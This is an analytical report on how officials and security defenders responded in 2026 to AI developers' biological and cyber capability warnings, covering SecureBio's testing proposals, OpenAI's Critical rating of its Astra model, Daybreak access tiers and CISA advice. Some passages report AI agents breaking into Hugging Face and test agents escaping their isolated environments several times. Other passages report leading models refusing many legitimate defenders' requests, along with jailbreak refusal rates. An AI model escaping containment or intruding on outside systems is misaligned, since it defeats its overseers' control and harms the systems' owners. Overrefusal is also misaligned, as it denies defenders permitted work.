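The cyber events of 2026 may have helped biosecurity indirectly. ChinaTalk attributes Washington's renewed interest in it to the brief ban on Claude Fable 5 and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On this account, officials were more willing to believe in biological dangers after seeing a supposedly theoretical cyber danger become real.

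The explanation is plausible, but it would be stronger if an official had given it. The government had other reasons to act in November, since its screening policy was long overdue and there was public pressure. The essay *Bioweapon.AI* describes an April 2026 *New York Times* investigation in which scientists shared chats where leading chatbots had given them detailed help with biological weapons. The investigation and the cyber events both came before the June letter and the November policy, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

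Some official documents began to mention AI. On 28 July the White House published rules against dangerous research on pathogens. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The rules derive from an order of May 2025 that did not mention AI, so officials had become more concerned about it since then. However, the group's task is to monitor the danger, which falls well short of defending against it.

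On 9 September, two Republican committee chairs in Congress asked federal science agencies about gaps in biosecurity, citing the biotechnology commission's 2025 report and naming the combination of biotechnology and AI among the emerging risks. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes bills that members of both parties introduced later that month to protect biological data and facilities from malicious actors. The cyber events might have influenced those bills, but they concern the security of laboratories' systems and data, and would do little to stop a beginner from making a pathogen.

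*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces American screening to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes the practices that followed as "a progression of reactive steps". To heed a forecast like OpenAI's, officials have to act before there is an event to react to.

### The Biodefense Commission's sixteenth priority

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an advisory group at the Atlantic Council think tank, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense. The programme, first published in 2021, lists technologies the Commission wants the United States to develop against biological threats. The Commission had held a public meeting on AI on 4 June.

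The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon when they used a leading model. It also cites the *Science* study of redesigned proteins that got past screening software, the Virology Capabilities Test, and the open letter from the day before the Commission's meeting. It does not mention ASL-3 or OpenAI's High designation.

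The test results behind the warnings thus reached the Commission, although its paper does not mention the warnings. The finding about weapons plans closely resembles Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4. A developer may influence biosecurity organisations more by publishing its experiments than by announcing which threshold it has applied.

The Commission was less careful with evidence that pointed the other way. It left out Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. It also wrote that the redesigned proteins had kept their function, although the researchers had relied on computer tests. It based its claims about how biological AI can help defenders partly on OpenAI's own announcements of GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense.

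The Commission called for investment in outbreak surveillance, medical countermeasures, secure testing of AI models, and ways of tracing an attack to its source. In November it published a follow-up paper on tracing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The Commission cannot allocate federal money, so its recommendations are evidence only of a change in priorities among biodefence specialists. If Congress funded any of the work and cited the Commission, that would be stronger evidence that defenders were acting on the warnings.

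### Outbreak detection

If someone gets past both an AI model's safeguards and a DNA supplier's checks, the next chance to limit the harm is to detect the outbreak early. OpenAI had suggested better detection in June 2025. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that detection "remains too reactive" because health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

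Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect. The Belfer Center recommends wider use of metagenomic sequencing, which can detect unfamiliar germs because it reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting a particular germ. It also recommends that the government monitor more wastewater and air, including in rural areas, and combine the results with hospital records in a single system that uses AI to find unusual patterns.

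The value of a few days can be large. Suppose that 100 people are infected and the number doubles every four days. Officials who notice 12 days later face three doublings:

100 × 2³ = 800 infections

Real outbreaks grow less regularly, and early detection helps only if officials can act on it. But monitoring helps with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so a government could justify paying for it without deciding how much AI has increased the danger. A new wastewater programme would therefore be weak evidence that a government was responding to OpenAI, unless officials gave AI as the reason. There seems to be no record of a government putting new money into detection in these months because of either company's designation.

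### SecureBio's case for independent testing

SecureBio argues that governments should prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model suddenly proves dangerous in biology. It thinks this moment would be harder to recognise than the cyber one in April. Testers can watch a cyber model find and exploit a flaw within a computer, but a biological model only advises someone who must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The danger from biological models is also likely to grow gradually.

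SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests of AI models into one score. The tests range from troubleshooting laboratory experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen across successive generations of models, though some newer models score below their predecessors. SecureBio explains that developers have trained these models to refuse risky questions, and the index counts a refusal against the model.

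This makes a single score hard to interpret. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the rest perfectly could score the same as one that tries them all and gets half wrong. The first would be far more dangerous in the hands of anyone who found a way around its refusals. Testers would need a version without safeguards to tell the two apart, which is one reason for SecureBio's first proposal.

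First, SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent tests of the biological abilities of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and dealt with the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits. At present, companies often decide what outsiders may test and need not act on the results. Second, SecureBio wants standard tests, so that scores for different models can be compared. Third, it wants developers, by default, to give advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity they have verified.

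These proposals would help correct a weakness in the 2025 warnings, where the companies made the decisive judgement themselves. They would also bring more work to organisations like SecureBio. The protection from lawsuits is risky because a company could pass an easy test and then have less reason to look for dangers it had missed. Virginia has taken a small step by ordering a study of independent verification, but according to SecureBio, developers would take part voluntarily.

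SecureBio also notes that models' biological and cyber scores have risen together, and expects biological capability to follow the same path as hacking. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gets better at reasoning and reading will tend to do better on both kinds of test, even if it is hardly more useful in a laboratory.

A reader of SecureBio's essay raised a related objection. The index is based on tests done on a computer, but someone has to make a biological weapon in a messy physical laboratory. The reader asked how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a beginner more dangerous there. Active Site's trial supports this objection, because models that did well on a virology exam had not noticeably helped novices complete the laboratory tasks.

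The direct answer would be to repeat the trial with each important new model, but this would be slow and expensive. If 5 percent of beginners succeed without AI, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 10 percent:

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

The standard multiplier for an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level is 7.85. Active Site's study had fewer than 80 participants in each group, and they worked for eight weeks. OpenAI gave 29 days' notice in its biology forecast.

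Written tests are still useful because they take far less time than laboratory trials. An evaluator could use the index to choose which models to test in a laboratory trial, then check whether those with higher scores help beginners more. Until several such trials have been done, a sharp rise in the index is a good reason to investigate a model and restrict access in the meantime, but a health agency can't use it to estimate how likely an attack has become.

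## OpenAI's Critical cyber warning about Astra, August to December 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. In biology, by contrast, it had treated successive models as High without being able to settle whether they reached that level. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and offered defenders a great deal of help that autumn. American agencies also issued advice, but the reasons they gave were attacks already under way and AI agents escaping from tests.

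### Twenty-seven days' notice

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of testing, and published it the next day. In the post, OpenAI explained what Critical means and which security controls it was tightening, but gave no test scores or release date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

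The lead time consists of the 24 days that remained in August and the first three days of September:

24 + 3 = 27 days

This notice was slightly shorter than OpenAI had given in biology, and less than half as long as the notice before its first High cyber model. Microsoft issued only one of its monthly batches of security fixes in that time, on 11 August. An organisation that learned of a flaw on the day of the warning, and took the median 43 days reported by Verizon to deal with it, would have finished on 19 September, 16 days after the release began.

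However, attackers did not gain all of Astra's abilities on release day. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to get it within days, with stronger safeguards than before. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate classifiers added a further check.

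If open-weight models needed another four to seven months to catch up, as AISI had estimated in July, they would match Astra between early January and early April 2027. That would give defenders about five to eight months from the warning. AISI's range may not apply if Astra was an unusually large jump.

### How OpenAI confirmed the designation

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, in which a model must build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra scored 100 percent, but that could partly reflect memory. The flaws were already public, so the model might have seen descriptions of them, or even finished exploits, in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

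OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. With only 20 flaws, each one moves a model's score by five percentage points. But Astra also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's developers did not know about, so it could hardly have memorised them.

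Specialists then led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is much better evidence than the exercise scores behind the December forecast because the targets were real products, but it still leaves some room for judgement about whether Astra reached Critical. One route to that level requires exploits for "many" critical systems without human help. OpenAI publicly described attacks on browser software and an operating system, and outsiders could not tell how much the specialists had steered the model. The scores on the fresh benchmark also came from the version of Astra meant for vetted defenders, which has looser restrictions than the one most customers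 use.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI acted on its own warning by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls, which included isolated test environments and limited network access, and by delaying parts of the model's development and release. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. But it attributed those pauses to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, so they were not a response to the Critical assessment.

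Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It announced in one post that the designation was confirmed and that its safeguards were sufficient. This is defensible, since the company had spent the previous weeks preparing for the result, but outsiders could not tell whether the framework's strictest rule had stopped any work or whether OpenAI had timed the designation to follow the safeguards.

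Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought Astra's slowdown might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do. She also noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. The company had deliberately lowered its safeguards for those tests, but such an escape would be more dangerous with a more capable model.

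OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would block some legitimate security work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. They could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

### Who received the stronger tools

On 10 August, three days after the warning, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with looser restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially to find flaws and test attacks. OpenAI can't have designed the tiers and trained a new model for them in three days, so it must have started this expansion before the warning.

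Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing requests from many defenders, a complaint the tiers were meant to address. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5 percent of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, carried out 95 percent.

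| Date in 2026 | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol with looser restrictions; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved members of Daybreak Blue and Red respectively |
| From 3 September | GPT-6 Astra with its normal safeguards | Selected Daybreak organisations, then paying customers |
| At Astra's launch | Astra for advanced security work | A small group of alpha testers |
| 5 November | Astra through Daybreak Blue, still in early testing | More organisations and individual researchers |
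| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks |

OpenAI had presented Daybreak Blue as the next step after the alpha testers, but it was still in early testing nine weeks after the release began, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. Even with Blue access, Astra refused every task in a test that involved exploiting known flaws in widely used server software, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. A team can review its own code without a model that will exploit flaws, but it needs one if it wants proof that a flaw is dangerous before interrupting a service.

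OpenAI classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on the day it released the model, so the classification gave no advance warning, though it would not have surprised anyone who had followed Astra. By late October, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Terra also met the Critical threshold. Google was offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, through a programme called Fairwind.

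The early users of GPT-6 Cyber included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. All three had been early users of Claude Mythos Preview or partners in Project Glasswing, so some of the best-equipped defenders again got the newest tools first. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, and that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

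Mozilla has confirmed part of this. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026) notes that Mozilla's security bulletin of 27 October credits OpenAI researchers with finding several flaws fixed in Firefox 159. A senior Mozilla engineer also said the model had helped ship fixes to millions of users. The Linux figures came from OpenAI alone. They concern attackers who already have an ordinary account on a machine, so the total is less alarming than it looks.

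One user's experience suggests that Daybreak's vetting was both too loose and too tight. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur who looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later it had found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The maintainers have since patched it. Justicz later complained that OpenAI had made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws. Someone with a stolen licence might have got the same help he did, and an honest professional would now have to use the weakened version.

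### Water systems and power plants

On the day it began releasing Astra, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks and other organisations with little money for security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets out subsidised access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. The company wanted defenders to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027.

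Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) pointed out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit costs OpenAI only what it spends to run the model, and a utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace a pump controller. This matters because many of these organisations also lack workers who understand the physical systems they are trying to protect, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) observed.

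Few results from real infrastructure are public. After attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and assistance. It says the states' and utilities' teams developed and checked patches without interrupting water service, but it does not name any utility or say how many flaws they fixed. OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes threat information to thousands of public bodies. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of them would take part.

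Dragos, an industrial security company, tested one of OpenAI's less restricted models on a mock power plant in a laboratory, giving it almost no instructions. The model identified the machines that controlled the plant, then found two zero-days in software that manages data from protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Dragos's chief AI officer on the test. OpenAI used the findings to tighten its safeguards, but they are better evidence of what an attacker might do to a power plant than of improved security at any plant.

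OpenAI's help fits its warning well, but this is again the company acting on its own warning. Attendance at its utility meetings is better evidence of how others responded, since sending staff takes some effort. Companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia came to the second meeting, held in the week of the release. But they also had a more direct reason to attend, because other water systems had just been attacked.

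### An open letter and four official documents

On 27 August, 20 days after the warning, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter on cyber defence, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several financial institutions. A week later, more than 150 had signed. The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread in the coming months, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) took this to mean that organisations had only months to prepare.

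Kumari, in *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*, thought the letter was more useful than earlier warnings because it gave each group something to do. It asked governments, for example, to share intelligence and pay for some of the work, and AI developers to provide access, money and training. But the signatories proposed no sums. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) discussed the letter alongside the Hugging Face attack and three break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, but did not mention Astra. Many signatories sell security products, so signing required little of them and might have brought in customers.

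The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main American agency for civilian cyber defence. Its output between June and December shows how hard it is to trace an official action to Astra.

| Document | Date in 2026 | Reported reason | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive to patch by real-world risk instead of severity scores | June | Better choice of what to fix first | Binding on federal agencies |
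| Framework for improving public records of software flaws | September | AI is increasing the number of flaws and straining the system | No deadlines |
| Guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency on isolating AI models during tests | 16 October | Models escaping from tests | Voluntary |
| Alert about attacks that use AI agents | 30 November | Attacks on American organisations | Advice |

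*CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the only binding measure, which came two months before OpenAI's warning. The October guidance was for AI developers (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). It closely fits the Hugging Face incident but would not help a hospital facing an attacker with a model like Astra.

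The November alert did address defenders. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had dealt with numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate parts of a break-in. CISA named five of the tools, including ARTEX, which the FBI had warned about on 13 November. It said the tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets with the same techniques as before. It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, improve detection and rehearse their response. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also links the advice to growing attacks.

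OpenAI's forecast and CISA's alert describe much the same danger, but CISA had evidence from its own incidents and did not need the forecast. The attacks did not depend on Astra either, since less capable models with the right software around them were already enough to keep a national agency busy.

CISA was also preparing for more flaws. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who ran the agency's vulnerability work, described a platform called Gold Eagle at a conference on 28 October. It would use AI to sort hundreds of thousands of reports about critical infrastructure. This was one of the more substantial preparations by any government, because a system of that size takes staff and money. Gazlay said it was needed because AI tools in general were producing so many findings. His own team had used a leading model to turn a minor flaw into one that let an attacker run code remotely,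 which may have been more persuasive than any developer's label.

### Larger budgets, few decisions

Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* found that by August many security leaders at large companies had new budgets and their boards' support to prepare for autonomous attacks. But they could not decide between tools that simulate attacks, tools that find flaws, outside testers and bug bounties. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin saw leaders overwhelmed by the number of products on offer. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, another security company, said they were stuck doing constant research because new capabilities kept appearing.

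This is some of the best evidence that a developer's announcement affected budgets, but the announcement was Anthropic's, not OpenAI's. Axios said the companies' difficulties began with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and also mentioned the Hugging Face attack and new open-weight models. The article gives no figures and names no company that had raised its budget. The people describing the problem all worked for firms that sell security. One of them, Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai, nevertheless advised customers to focus on fundamentals such as detection and repair, and not to expect an "AI easy button" from the developers.

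Later figures support the claim about money. In September the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double, from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026. But most of the year was over by then, and companies had probably committed much of the money before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of Astra.

It is much less clear whether the money led to faster repairs. Google's threat intelligence group reported in October that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. In ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber said that better records of flaws would not shrink anyone's backlog of patches. But the raw count overstates how much repair work is needed. Gazlay told his audience that most flaws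 "can be safely ignored", and that agencies should concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers were known to be using.

One encouraging sign came on 8 November, when Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). Six days earlier, more than 4,000 reported flaws in open-source projects still had no known patch, by Anthropic's count. Both could be right, because the kernel has many more developers than most of those projects. Neither shows how quickly ordinary organisations installed the fixes.

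### What could defenders do with the word "Critical"?

Defenders arguably learned very little from a label OpenAI had given its own model. CISA's advice and Antani's are the same for High and Critical, so the move from one to the other did not change what a hospital should do. The leaders Axios described already had money and were alarmed enough, and one more warning without instructions may have added to their confusion.

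The usual reply is that early disclosure lets governments and software makers plan. OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, and testers need time to arrange secure facilities. Security companies can build new models into their products, and on the day the release began, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services based on its cyber models. Maintainers who receive a report of a zero-day can start fixing it at once.

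But all of these people had private dealings with OpenAI and learned much more than the public did. Their preparations support telling testers, vendors and maintainers early, but do not show that the 7 August announcement helped anyone who had only the announcement to go on. Its benefits to such a reader were modest but real: it could support a request for money or a decision to bring forward a planned rehearsal.

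The September post was more useful because OpenAI described the targets. A security manager could infer that browsers and operating systems deserved attention first, and check that both were set to update automatically. But the release was two days away. If OpenAI already knew in early August which kinds of software Astra was good at attacking, it could have said so then without naming a product or helping an attacker, and readers would have had most of a month to act.
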